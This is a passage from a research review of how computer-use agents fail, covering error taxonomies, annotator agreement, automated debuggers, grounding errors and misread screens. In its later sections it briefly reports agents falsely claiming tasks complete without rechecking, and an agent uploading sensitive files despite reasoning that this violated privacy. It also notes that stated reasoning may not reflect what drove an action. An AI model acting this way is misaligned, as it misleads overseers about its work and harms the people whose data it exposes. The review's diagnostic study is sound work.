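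In that audit, the two human groups reached a kappa of 0.59 on the 104 runs they both labelled, while kappa between a human group and a model ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. These figures are lower than they would be for typical runs, because the 104 include all 74 on which the models had disagreed. They also appear to measure agreement on verdicts rather than causes. The human groups' raw agreement of 85.6% implies chance agreement of about 65%, which is plausible for a verdict that is usually "genuine failure" but much too high for a choice among nine causes. It is therefore unclear how well the human groups agreed on causes.

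Trained annotators can agree closely on root causes. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 30 failed runs from several kinds of agent, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.89. But the team had developed its categories on the same kinds of run and refined the definitions as it went. *CodeTracer* reports a kappa of 0.73 for the critical step in a random 15% of its runs.

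CUADebug's 94.6% is probably higher than new annotators would reach without a proposal to read, and the 0.41 may be due as much to the two language models as to the difficulty of the question. The lead of reasoning and control over the other categories is large enough that a good deal of relabelling would not erase it. The order of perception and grounding is less certain, since moving six runs from one to the other would reverse it.

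### Automatic diagnosis

Diagnosing runs by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, and 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore built CUADebugger, a language model that chooses which steps of a failed run to inspect. For each step, it receives the action, the agent's reasoning, and the screenshots from before and after. It writes a short note before moving to another step. At the end, it submits a root step, a subtype, its evidence and a correction.

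They compared its answers with the human labels on Claude's 144 runs, using three different models as the debugger.

| What the debugger got right | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 53.5% | 61.1% | 57.6% |
| Subtype | 36.8% | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Exact step | 29.2% | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| Step, to within two | 47.9% | 45.1% | 46.5% |
| Subtype and exact step | 19.4% | 15.3% | 14.6% |

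The best debugger got both the subtype and the step right in 28 of 144 runs (19.4%). When the same model received the run in a single prompt, with no tools for inspecting steps, it got both right in 11.1%. All three models scored higher with the tools on this set, but the two methods also gave the model different screenshots, so the gain may not come from choosing steps to inspect. On the smaller sets of 30 runs, the debugger was sometimes no better than the single prompt, or slightly worse.

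Gemini scored 53.5% on naming the error category, only slightly above the 52.8% that a program would score by always answering "reasoning and control", the human label for 76 of these 144 runs. Gemini did better on the questions that are harder to guess, such as the exact step.

Newer models still find this difficult. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested five models on 270 failed runs, of which 107 came from OSWorld-Verified and OSWorld 2.0 and the rest from simulated household robots. The computer runs had a median length of 167 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working with software that let it look up steps and images, had the best overall result. It identified both the stage and the mechanism of the source error in 22.6% of runs. (The labels differ from CUADebug's, so this is not a direct comparison with 19.4%.)

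GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.7 out of 100 for citing relevant and accurate evidence, but only 39.3 for locating the source of the error, even with partial credit for near misses. A convincing explanation that cites real screenshots may therefore still identify the wrong step. Long runs often contain several visible mistakes, and a later one may be easier to document than the original error.

Zhao and colleagues judged that verifying the diagnosis required visual evidence for 145 of the 270 runs, including all 12 from OSWorld-Verified. When they removed every image, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the mechanism fell from 36.6% to 29.0% on these 145 runs.

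Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce the categories without being given them. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with an empty list and diagnosed Claude's failed runs one at a time. After each diagnosis, it could reuse a subtype, add one, or refine, split or merge those already on the list. The researchers repeated this with the runs in four random orders.

The four lists had no subtype names in common. One was organized around perception and interaction, while another used headings such as "policy" and "evaluator". Because different names can have the same meaning, the researchers used a language model to map each list onto the human taxonomy. Each list covered between 15% and 28% of the human subtypes, and all four together covered about 40%. The lists differed partly because three of the four attempts stopped after 47 to 55 runs and so worked from different cases. But the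 fourth attempt, which covered all 144 runs, ended with 40 subtypes and was still adding more.

Excluding impossible tasks, the model using its own list of error categories found the exact root step in 25.6% of runs, close to the 29.2% that CUADebugger achieved with the human taxonomy on the full set. Its subtype accuracy was only 4.8%, compared with CUADebugger's 36.8%. The two sets of runs differ, and translating between taxonomies probably added errors, but lacking a fixed taxonomy seems to have made it much harder to name errors than to find them. Percentages based on categories that a model invented for one set of runs are therefore hard to compare with percentages from another set.

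### Counting one error or all of them

Even with perfect labels, the percentages would depend on which errors an analyst counts. CUADebug counts only the first causal error, and several other studies use similar rules. Dong, Ma and colleagues label the earliest failure that makes the run unsuccessful, even if a later symptom is more visible. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents that also receive first-person video, labels the earliest error that contributes to the failure and is never corrected by the agent.

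Barke and colleagues look for the first "unrecoverable" failure, which in practice means the earliest one from which the agent does not recover, even if it could have. In the invented March example, the agent ticked May at step 4 and never corrected the mistake, though it could have done so at any time until it sent the message at step 7.

Variants of the rule can select different steps in real runs as well. Barke and colleagues re-examined a failed run from an earlier dataset. The dataset's annotators had blamed an error at one step, but the agent recovered from that error by handing the work to a different tool. The run failed only later, when the agent invented a file path.

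In the WebArena-Lite audit, Gan and colleagues instead looked for the "first consequential error". This is the first point at which something the agent did, failed to do or believed without evidence made it clearly less likely to finish in the steps it had left. Harmless exploration does not count, but whether exploration is harmless depends on the step budget. A five-step detour may be harmless for an agent with 25 actions and serious for one with 15. The reviewer must also estimate a probability, whereas finding the first causal error means identifying what led to the failure that occurred.

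The remaining option is to record every error. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, uses its error taxonomy to find all the points of failure in a run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks only the steps that contributed to the failure, and does not count a reasonable first attempt as an error.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose that 100 runs failed (the numbers here are invented). In 40, the agent misread a screen, repeated a useless action and then stopped too early. In 30, it chose a slow but workable plan and then repeated a useless action until it ran out of steps. In the other 30, its only error was choosing a plan that could not work.

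| Error | First causal error | First consequential error | Runs that contain it | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread screen | 40% | 40% | 40% | 19% |
| Poor plan | 60% | 30% | 60% | 29% |
| Repeated useless action | 0% | 30% | 70% | 33% |
| Early stop | 0% | 0% | 40% | 19% |

Repetition is absent from the first column but is the most common error in the last two, although every column covers the same runs. The second column is based on the assumption that reviewers thought the slow plan left enough steps to finish, so they blamed the repetition that followed. Stricter reviewers would move those 30 runs back to "poor plan". The last two columns count every error but use different denominators. The percentages of runs add up to more than 100 because one run can contain several errors.

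Labeling only one failure per run can leave out most of the failures. Barke and colleagues marked every failure before choosing the critical one. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share web and file tasks, they found 295 failures, or nearly seven per run. Counting only the critical failure in each run leaves out 251 of them. A type of failure that occurred exactly once in every run would appear in 100% of runs but make up only 15% of all failures. The choice between labeling one failure per run and counting them all would matter less for the other two systems for which they give totals, which had 55 failures in 42 runs and 52 in 39.

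A list of root causes is more useful to developers who want to prevent failures, because they need to know how failures start. For a monitor that interrupts an agent in trouble, the full count of errors is more useful, since a loop is worth detecting whatever led to it.

The categories also affect what an analyst can find. Neither Dong, Ma and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues have a separate category for misreading a screen, so their reviewers had to put those errors under another heading, such as a missed check or a wrong value. CUADebug has one, but its 18% for perception can't be compared with a figure from either audit.

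## Grounding errors, where the intention is right and the target is wrong

After an agent decides what to click, it has to convert that decision into a pair of screen coordinates or the number that identifies an element. Researchers call this conversion grounding, and a failure in it is a grounding error.

Two 2024 error analyses of agents on OSWorld found grounding errors in more than half of failed runs, while two from 2026 attribute roughly a tenth of failed runs to them. Agents have probably become better at clicking, but researchers also changed what they counted, so the difference between these figures does not measure how much agents improved.

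### From an intention to a click

Suppose the agent has to click a Save button on a 1,920 × 1,080 screen. If it has only a screenshot, it must estimate a point on the button, such as (1412, 868). If it has the text table that Xie and colleagues made from the accessibility tree, it can calculate the point. A button 64 pixels wide and 36 high, with its top left corner at (1380, 850), has its centre at (1380 + 32, 850 + 18), or (1412, 868). With Set-of-Marks, the agent only writes the number drawn beside the button, and software looks up the coordinates.

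When Xie and colleagues tested smaller screenshots, agents still had to give coordinates for the full-size screen. At 40% of the original width and height, the Save button would appear at about (565, 347), and the agent would have to scale that back up to (1412, 868). The researchers suspect this mismatch is one reason agents with only screenshots did worse as the screenshots shrank. Consistent with this, agents that used numbered boxes instead of coordinates did better at 40% than at full size.

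Agashe, Han and colleagues (2024) later tried to make the conversion easier in *Agent S* by numbering every element in the accessibility tree and using text recognition to add visible text that the tree lacked. Their agent writes an action that specifies, for example, one left click on element 41.

Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent S2*, dropped the accessibility tree and divided the work between models. A general model chooses an action from the screenshot and describes its target in words. A separate grounding model uses the description and the screenshot to produce coordinates. When the team tried different grounding models, small ones trained for this task outperformed the much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Finding a target on a screen therefore seems to be a partly separate skill from planning what to do with it.

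### Targets that agents miss

Small targets are easy to miss. To select a sentence, an agent has to start and end its drag at the exact edges of words. Spreadsheet cells are also hard to hit, because users can resize them and scrolling moves them.

Agent S2 has special tools for text and spreadsheets. With the text tool, the agent supplies the first and last words of a passage, and text recognition finds their positions. The spreadsheet tool writes values straight into the named cells, so the agent doesn't have to click on them. Agashe, Wong and colleagues reran tasks that had used these tools. Without the text tool, the share of subtasks completed fell from 70.6% to 65.2%, and without the spreadsheet tool it fell from 73.7% to 69.4%. In a separate test on 65 OSWorld tasks, sending each action to the most suitable tool raised the success rate from 33.85% to 38.46%, a gain of three tasks.

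Numbering the elements prevents near misses, but the agent can still pick the number of a neighbouring or similar-looking element. Agent S could also fail with the right number, because it clicked the centre of an element even when the task needed a more precise spot. Similar icons cause errors in any format, and a wrong toolbar icon is the root cause in one case that Zhang and colleagues describe.

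Changes to the window layout can also make an agent fail. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their agent succeeded about half the time, then moved the windows, shrank them to their minimum size or covered the screen with unrelated programs. Success fell by roughly 60% to 80%. The agent chose numbered boxes instead of estimating coordinates, so poor coordinate estimates can't explain the drop. It sometimes switched windows but failed to maximize the one it needed, which is as much a planning problem as a grounding one.

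An agent can also hit the right element with the wrong kind of click, such as a single click on a file that needs a double click to open. Zhang and colleagues classify these mistakes as grounding errors, though they found few.

### Telling a missed click from a misread screen

The final screen often looks the same whether the agent missed its target or misread the page. To tell the two apart, an analyst checks whether the agent named the correct target, and then whether the action reached it. In this version of the coffee order, the home address is listed first and the office address second.

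| What the agent wrote | What it clicked | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| "Select the office address" | The link below it, which opens a form for a new address | Grounding error |
| "The first address is the office, so select it" | The first address | Misread state |
| "Select the office address" | The office address, with a right click that opens a menu | Wrong click type |
| "Select the address" | The first address | Undetermined |

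The test works only if the agent named a specific target. Agents with a separate grounding model are easier to diagnose, because the description the planning model passes to it records the intention. If the description is accurate and the coordinates are wrong, the error is in the grounding model. If two buttons on the screen fit the description, the planning model's description was not precise enough.

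Researchers have not always defined grounding errors this way. Xie and colleagues gave three examples of poor grounding in Claude 3. The model treated double-clicking a file as a way to select it, confused column B of a spreadsheet with column C, and typed replacement text in VS Code without clicking the button to replace every match. Only the spreadsheet error might be a grounding error under the test, and only if the model wrote "column B" and clicked C. If it mistook column B for column C, it misread the screen. In the double-click example, the model misunderstood what the operation does, and in VS Code it seems to have left a step out of its plan.

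### Grounding errors from 2024 to 2026

In the original OSWorld paper, Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs from several experimental settings and found inaccurate mouse clicks, the most common error, in more than 75%. The agents had often written detailed, correct steps in their code comments and then clicked in the wrong place, so Xie and colleagues concluded that the agents planned well but executed badly.

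Agashe, Han and colleagues analyzed Agent S's failures on a sample of 65 OSWorld tasks. They found grounding errors in 53.06% of the failed runs, planning errors in 34.69% and execution errors, such as repeated actions, in 79.59%. One run could have all three. The percentages fit 26, 17 and 39 of 49 failed runs, which would make grounding errors 32% of all the errors labeled.

Agent S made grounding errors in 75% of its failed office tasks but in none of its failed operating-system tasks, where agents can do much of the work by typing commands.

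In 2025, Agashe, Wong and colleagues found that planning failures were the most frequent kind in Agent S2 and that grounding errors were relatively less common than in the earlier studies. They also defined grounding errors more narrowly. They counted a run as a grounding failure if the coordinates did not match the description, and had separate categories for an agent that could not find an element or could not operate it. The Agent S analysis had no such categories, so some of those runs might have counted as grounding errors there.

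The 2026 figures are lower still. Dong, Ma and colleagues attributed 9 of 122 genuine failures to grounding, and Zhang and colleagues attributed 25 of 204.

| Study | Agents | Failed runs | What the figure counts | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4V agents in several settings | 550 | Runs with an inaccurate click | Over 75% |
| Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024 | Agent S | About 49 | Runs with a grounding error | 53% |
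| Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025 | Agent S2 | From a subset of OSWorld | Runs by type of failure, with narrower categories | Less common than planning |
| Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026 | Several web and desktop agents | 122 | Earliest decisive failure | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3.5 | 204 | First causal error | 12% |

The fall from 75% to 7% isn't a reliable trend because the two figures count different things. The 2024 figures include any run in which the agent missed a target, even if it corrected the miss and failed later for another reason, while the 2026 figures include only runs that failed because of the miss. Applying the newer rule to the 550 runs from 2024 would almost certainly give a figure below 75%, but nobody has published that count.

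The newer categories can also hide misses. Dong, Ma and colleagues have a separate label for an agent that has a workable plan but keeps repeating an action without noticing that the action has no effect. If the action is a click that lands beside its target, the reviewer has to decide whether the miss or the failure to notice it was decisive. An agent can usually recover from a single miss, so choosing the failure to notice will often seem more reasonable.

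The same thing can happen in web studies. Gan and colleagues define one failure mode as a click that leaves the page and the task unchanged and that the agent does not repair. Both a click on blank space and an accurate click on a button that does nothing would fit. Another mode, an action that the system cannot execute, includes commands with an invalid element. Both definitions describe what happened on the page, so they don't establish whether the agent intended the right target.

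The samples also differ. All the runs in the other four studies came from OSWorld, but 75 of the 122 runs in Dong, Ma and colleagues' study came from web benchmarks. Even within one study, the choice of model has a large effect. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the difference between Claude (8%) and the other two models combined (23%) is larger than the gap between the two 2026 studies.

Success rates are better evidence of improvement. Agent S made a grounding error in about 26 of 65 attempts (40%), though some of those runs might have failed anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld tasks in June 2026, so missed clicks caused it to fail at most 16.5% of them. It may still miss targets often but notice and try again.

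### Evidence that grounding is still weak

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that current models still often miss targets. The benchmark tested 22 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from five kinds of agent work. The 200 questions in the web category show phone and desktop screens as well as web pages, and ask where to click or what to do next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest in that category, at 47%, when it reasoned at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.5%. Grounding errors made up 78% of its analyzed errors, and it rarely misunderstood the task.

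The design of the questions partly explains this. Two of the four source datasets in the web category test only whether a model can find the right place to click. The wrong options, many of them written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, include points a few pixels outside the target and elements that resemble it. Human reviewers then removed questions that seemed too easy. With extended reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wrong options were probably very misleading.

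The labels also have weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified its own errors, and people checked 100 of the labels across all five categories. The definition of a grounding error includes confusing the target with something similar nearby, which someone analyzing a full run might call a misreading.

Still, the clicking questions cannot explain the whole result. Gupta and colleagues sampled the errors evenly across the source datasets. If that means equal numbers from each, then 50 of every 100 errors in the web category came from the two clicking datasets. Even if all 50 were grounding errors, the total of 78 requires at least 28 more among the other 50. Grounding would then account for at least 56% of the errors on questions about the next action. (Some of those questions also offer coordinates as answers.)

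AgentVQA and the 2026 run analyses measure different things, so both results can be right. A model answering an AgentVQA question has one attempt and never sees what its click would have done. An agent in a run gets a new screenshot after every action, and a miss that it corrects on the next step won't be counted as the cause of a failure. If agents miss fairly often but usually recover, we would expect many grounding errors on single questions and a small share of failed runs attributed to grounding.

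### How a missed click becomes a long failure

When an agent doesn't recover, one miss can use up many of its allowed steps. Xie and colleagues found that some agents kept missing and adjusting their clicks until they had few steps left. Others clicked the wrong thing, which opened a pop-up or an unrelated program, and lacked enough knowledge of the software to get back.

The clearest account of the repeated miss comes from research on why agents are slow. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2 on a tenth of OSWorld's tasks. A longer version of the paper adds GTA1, another open-source agent, run on 39 tasks with a limit of 100 steps. At each step of a GTA1 run, OpenAI's o3 proposes several actions in parallel and picks one, and a small grounding model turns that action into coordinates.

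In one run, GTA1 had to open a folder in VS Code. The planner correctly proposed clicking the blue "Open" button, but the grounding model could not locate it precisely. The agent kept repeating the step, and the run failed after 100 steps. A correct plan with wrong coordinates appeared in 23% of GTA1's failures, which is at most nine runs if "failures" means failed runs, since there were only 39 tasks. The longer *OSWorld-Human* reports that poor grounding added up to 30 steps to a single task, which suggests that repeated misses did not use up all 100 steps of the VS Code run.

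The division of work between the models may explain why GTA1 got stuck. The grounding model receives only the current screenshot and the proposed action. If a click changes nothing and the planner repeats its instruction, the grounding model gets nearly the same input and is likely to choose the same point again. The planner has to change the description or the method. In one run, Agent S2 switched to the text tool after it failed to select a paragraph with the visual grounding model.

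Repeated misses also add time and cost. Grounding took less than 2% of GTA1's time and less than 1% of its cost, but every failed click leads to another round of planning, with at least four calls to o3. Later rounds cost more because the prompt includes the history of the run. In Agent S2, Abhyankar and colleagues found that a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

GTA1 also had no efficient way to undo a mistake. After a wrong step, it often took several more steps before it detected the error. It then tried to recover with new actions instead of returning directly to the last correct state. An analyst who looks only at the end of such a run will see an agent wandering through menus, perhaps dozens of steps after the wrong click.

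A single missed click can make a task fail. Suppose the agent in the coffee example aims at the office address but clicks the blank space beside it, so the home address stays selected. If the agent assumes that the click worked and places the order, the parcel goes to the house. The grounding error has then led to a second error, a false belief about the page. If the record does not show where the click landed, the run will look like one in which the agent misread the address, or noticed the wrong address and ordered anyway.

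## Misread screens that look like abandoned subgoals

An agent can leave out part of a task unintentionally when it misreads the screen and concludes that a subgoal is already met or is impossible. Given that belief, it makes sense for the agent to move on, and the run ends with the subgoal undone. To someone reading the list of actions, the agent appears to have done most of the task and skipped a part.

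Whether the agent abandoned the subgoal depends on how it misread the screen. If it mistook the ticked home address for the office address, it treated the subgoal as met and abandoned nothing. If it overlooked the office address in the list, concluded that the shop had no such address on file, and sent the filters home, it abandoned a subgoal that it treated as unmet. The label "abandoned subgoal" is then correct but misleading, because the first causal error is the overlooked address. Training this agent to be more persistent would probably change little.

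*HalluClear* (2026), which classifies the errors of agents that use graphical interfaces, lists four ways an agent can misperceive a screen. It may see an element that does not exist, mistake the properties of one that does, mistake how elements relate to each other, or misjudge the state of the whole screen. An agent can skip a subgoal because it wrongly believes that an option is selected, which is a mistake about a property, or that a form has gone through, which is a mistake about the state of the whole screen.

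An agent can also keep a false belief after it can no longer see the screen that contradicted it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that an agent's written reasoning stores beliefs for later steps, so an error in it can spread and lead to harmful actions. If the agent wrongly notes at step 8 that the office address is set, it may still rely on that note at step 15, when it no longer receives the screenshot from step 8.

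### A line chart without lines

Zhang and colleagues describe a case from LibreOffice Calc, the spreadsheet program in OSWorld. The agent had to compute total sales for each month in a new row named "Total" and make a line chart with the months on the horizontal axis. At step 21, in the chart wizard, it reasoned that the subtype "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The agent continued through the wizard, and the finished chart had points with no lines between them.

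Two annotators chose step 21 as the root cause, labeled it misrecognized content, and were highly confident in the diagnosis. The run must have come from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because all eight failures with that label did.

Continuing was correct given the agent's belief that "Points and Lines" was already selected, because clicking a selected option again would have achieved nothing. The misreading therefore appears in the action log only as a missing click. An analyst with only the log sees the agent add the totals, open the wizard, leave the subtype unchanged and finish the chart, as if it had ignored the request for lines. The agent's reasoning at step 21 makes this unlikely, because the agent named the right option and wrongly believed it was selected.

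Few cases will be this clear. If the agent had written only that the chart type looked right, an analyst could not tell whether it had misread the highlight, thought that a chart of points counted as a line chart, or never thought about lines at all. Diagnosing a misread screen requires a specific claim from the agent and a screenshot from the same step that contradicts it.

### A sales report that the agent never ran

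Similarly, in task 149 of WebArena-Lite, the agent set the dates for a February sales report but never ran it. The published evidence is not enough to determine why.

This happened in a run with Guide Text, the written hints about routes and required fields. The same agent completed the task without Guide Text, so it could run the report. Gan and colleagues note that a guide can do harm when it leaves out the final confirmation, but they do not say whether this task's guide did. With only one attempt per setting, the difference could also be chance.

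At least three explanations fit the run. The agent may have mistaken something else on the page for the February report, such as a table left over from an earlier report. It may never have recognized that it needed to run the report. Or it may have known that the step remained and stopped anyway.

The agent updated its notes on progress and next steps after every action, so those notes could show which explanation is right. If the agent had marked the report as finished while the screenshot showed only a form with dates, it misread the page. If running the report never appeared among the next steps, the agent left it out of its plan, and the analyst should check whether Guide Text left it out too. If the step was still listed when the agent stopped, the agent either gave it up or ended the run by mistake. Gan and colleagues mention only that the agent recorded substantial progress in its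 notes. That fits all three explanations, since an agent that knows one step is missing could record the same thing.

Gan and colleagues' reviewers gave these notes the lowest priority when they judged whether a task was complete. An analyst trying to find out what the agent believed should read them first, because a note that is wrong about the website is good evidence of a misreading, even though it is poor evidence that the task succeeded.

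The original WebArena study has a case with a more obvious explanation. Asked for the best-selling product of 2022, a GPT-4 agent took its answer from the home page of the store's management site, which lists best sellers by recent purchases. Here too the agent never generated the report with the historical figures, but the home page contained a list it could mistake for the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a tendency to use the first related information without checking that it is relevant. An analyst working on task 149 can check whether anything on the page resembled a finished February report. If nothing did, a misreading becomes less likely.

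Some agents stop just before finishing for another reason. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes an agent that had to save a Word file as a PDF. It found the export option and chose PDF but never clicked the final Save button. The study attributes the failure to not recognizing when a choice takes effect. If that is right, the agent may have read every label correctly but misunderstood how the program works, so better vision would not help.

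### Pages that report a false success

Sometimes the agent reads the page correctly, but the page is wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan et al., 2026) ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, once on the normal site and once with a change that made the task harder. One group of changes made the server report that a request had succeeded when it had stored nothing, so the page could show a "Saved" message even though nothing had been saved.

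Six agents that read pages as text made 504 runs under these changes, and 70% failed. The false reply did not cause all of those failures, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the unmodified sites.

An agent that trusts a false "Saved" message makes the mistake of moving on without reopening the record to check. It has read the screen correctly and has not abandoned the subgoal. Its actions look the same as they would after a misreading, so an analyst who finds "Saved" in a screenshot needs to check the site's stored data before concluding that the agent misread the screen.

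### Finished subgoals that the agent takes for unfinished

An agent can also misread the screen and keep working on a subgoal it has already met. The GPT-4 agent that overlooked "DMV area" in a search box kept retyping the term until it ran out of steps. Zhou and colleagues add that the agent often ignored its previous action, even though the prompt included it.

Such a run is missing everything the task required after the search. An analyst who compares the final state with a list of subgoals might conclude that the agent abandoned the later ones, when it never reached them. The analyst has to read the steps to see the repeated command, which shows that the agent was stuck on the search.

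The agent worked from the accessibility tree, so small print or a blurred image cannot explain the error. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on dialogue caused it, because small differences in wording rarely matter in dialogue and a model may learn to overlook them.

Newer agents can also fail to recognize finished work. In an Excel run from *Are We There Yet?*, the agent created a new sheet but, instead of declaring the task done, kept using the same control and added more sheets. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports something similar for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report completion in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. These runs do not prove a misreading, because an agent may see that the goal is met and still not stop.

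### What the agent wrote about the missing subgoal

Reading the agent's reasoning about the missing subgoal is usually the quickest way to narrow down the cause. In the examples below, the coffee filters went to the house instead of the office.

| How the reasoning treats the subgoal | Example | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it and wrongly calls it done | "The office address is selected, so place the order" | Misread state | Whether the observation contradicted the claim |
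| Never mentions it | "The filters are in the cart, so place the order" | Omission | Whether the first plan or the notes included it |
| Calls it unmet and moves on | "The address is still home, but I will order anyway" | Abandoned subgoal | The reason for moving on, and whether it is true |
| Replaces it with another aim | "Home delivery is faster, so home is better" | Task reinterpretation or goal drift | The step at which the new aim first appears |

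An agent that falsely claims a subgoal is done has misread the screen only if its observation contained the information that contradicts the claim. If the address list was below the visible part of the page, the agent was guessing about content it had not seen. It needs to scroll down and check rather than read more accurately.

*RUIBench* (2026) distinguishes failing to look again from misreading an image in robot tasks. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which controlled the robots, claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes. In a later analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh model given the final camera images detected 70.2% of Claude Code's failures and 80.9% of Codex's. Claude Code had made 69.7% of its claims without rechecking, and Codex 92.1%, so most of the claims did not come from misjudging a final image. Web and desktop agents usually get a new observation after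 every action, so they should miss the final state this way less often. But an OSWorld agent that puts several mouse and keyboard commands into one script does not see the screens in between.

A false claim of completion may also have begun with a missed click. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to stream a video from a web address in the VLC media player. It opened the right window, missed the Play button and wrongly assumed that the task was complete. Judged by the agent's reasoning alone, this run would belong in the first row of the table, but the first causal error is the missed click, which is a grounding error.

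An agent's failure to mention a subgoal is the hardest evidence to interpret. Agents tend to write about what they will do next, so an agent that misread the address on the screen as the office address might not mention it. An early plan helps. If the plan included setting the office address and the agent later stopped mentioning it, the analyst should look for the step where the agent might have misread the address as already set. If the first plan left out the address, the agent probably dropped that subgoal before it saw the checkout page.

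When an agent admits that a subgoal is unmet, the reason it gives helps distinguish a misread screen from an abandoned subgoal. Suppose the agent writes, "There is no office address on file." The analyst can check the page, and if the address was in the list, the agent gave up because it had misread the page. If the agent instead writes that changing the address would take too long, it read the page correctly and chose to stop.

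### Whether the stated reasoning drove the action

The table's accuracy depends on the agent's stated reasoning. Language models' reasoning is not always faithful, meaning that it does not always cause the answer or action that follows it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its decision. *Verify Before You Commit* cites earlier experiments in which altering the written reasoning had little effect on a model's predictions, which suggests that the text sometimes justifies a choice the model has already made.

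*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes contrary evidence from experiments in which Chen and colleagues intervened on models' internal processing during arithmetic tasks. Intermediate reasoning made sufficiently large models considerably more confident in their solutions, but smaller models showed no such causal link. This is somewhat reassuring because current agents mostly run on large models, but the result may not apply to a task as different from arithmetic as judging whether a box is ticked.

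Studies have found that agents that operate screens do not always act in line with their stated reasoning. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a GPT-4.1 agent correctly reasoned that uploading sensitive files to a public shared space would violate privacy, then uploaded them. An analyst who trusted the reasoning would expect the agent to stop. *PACT* (2026) reports that an agent can plan a valid next step in its reasoning and then fail to carry it out.

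*PACT* also gives a reason for caution when an agent's words match its action. Rewarding an agent for consistency can teach it to change its plan to fit a wrong action. In the coffee order, the model might then have written "The office address is selected" to justify a click on "Place order" that it was going to make anyway, in which case the misreading in the text would not have caused the failure.

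*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) defines faithfulness at a single step by two requirements, that the agent's response rest on what the interface shows and that its action match its stated intention. An analyst can check both against a recorded run. The chart agent failed the first requirement, because its claim contradicted the screenshot, but met the second, because it acted on that claim. The agent that uploaded the files failed the second, because it acted against its own correct reasoning about what it was doing.

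Passing both checks does not prove that the reasoning caused the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess from recorded reasoning and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they can establish only by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes. A diagnosis based only on a recorded run therefore remains a hypothesis until someone does that test.

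A record is stronger evidence that an agent misread the screen when several of the agent's actions fit the same misreading. Suppose an agent ordering coffee wrongly writes that the office address is selected, later picks a delivery time when the office is open, and addresses the delivery note to the receptionist. Each of these actions makes sense only if the agent thought the office address was selected. A single statement to that effect just before the order would be much weaker evidence.

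### How many failures involve a misreading

CUADebug's labels allow a rough estimate of how many failures begin with a misreading, but the estimate depends on what counts as a misreading. The totals below were calculated for this report by regrouping Zhang and colleagues' published counts for the 204 failed OSWorld runs. Each row after the first adds cases to the row above.

| What counts as a misreading | Runs | Share of 204 |
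|---|---|---|
| Perception errors in which the agent got the content itself wrong | 22 | 11% |
| All perception errors (adds 14 cases of misunderstood meaning) | 36 | 18% |
| Adds misread results of actions (7) | 43 | 21% |
| Adds misjudged progress (18) | 61 | 30% |
| Adds lost context (2) and false memory (2) | 65 | 32% |

CUADebug's perception category alone gives 18%, and adding all four reasoning labels gives 32%. A definition stricter than either would exclude the 14 cases in which the agent saw the content correctly but misunderstood what it meant for the task. The agent that mistook recent best sellers for the best sellers of 2022 probably made that kind of error, and may have read every product name correctly.

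Among the reasoning labels, misread action results have the strongest case for inclusion, since the agent misinterprets the feedback that follows its action. Misjudged progress is the largest addition and the least certain. Under reasoning and control, Zhang and colleagues include an agent that declared success while unfinished work was visible on the screen, and it may well have misread that screen. But an agent that reads every screen correctly can also stop early because it forgot a requirement. The misjudged progress label also covers agents that fail to stop when they should.

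The other four cases may not involve the current screen. An agent that loses context may have dropped part of the instruction, and a false memory is about an earlier part of the run.

The wider definition mostly affects Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which produced 26 of the 29 added cases. Its share of failures involving a misreading rises from 17% to 35%, while Gemini's rises from 27% to 37% and Qwen's stays at 10%. Claude therefore goes from well below Gemini to almost level with it, though the comparison is rough because there are only 30 runs each for Gemini and Qwen.

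Subgoals that an agent actually dropped are more likely to be among CUADebug's 23 decomposition failures and 11 constraint violations. A decomposition failure can be a plan with missing steps, and a constraint violation is an explicit requirement that the agent ignored. In both cases, the agent can lose the subgoal before it reaches the relevant screen, without misreading that screen. The two categories total 34 runs, or 17%, but this is not a count of dropped subgoals, because decomposition failures also include wrong subgoals and steps in the wrong order. Some ignored requirements may also turn out to be misreadings when an analyst looks at the screenshots.

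None of CUADebug's 30 subtypes describes an agent that knows a subgoal is unmet and gives up on it, so the paper can't show how often agents abandon subgoals in this strict sense.

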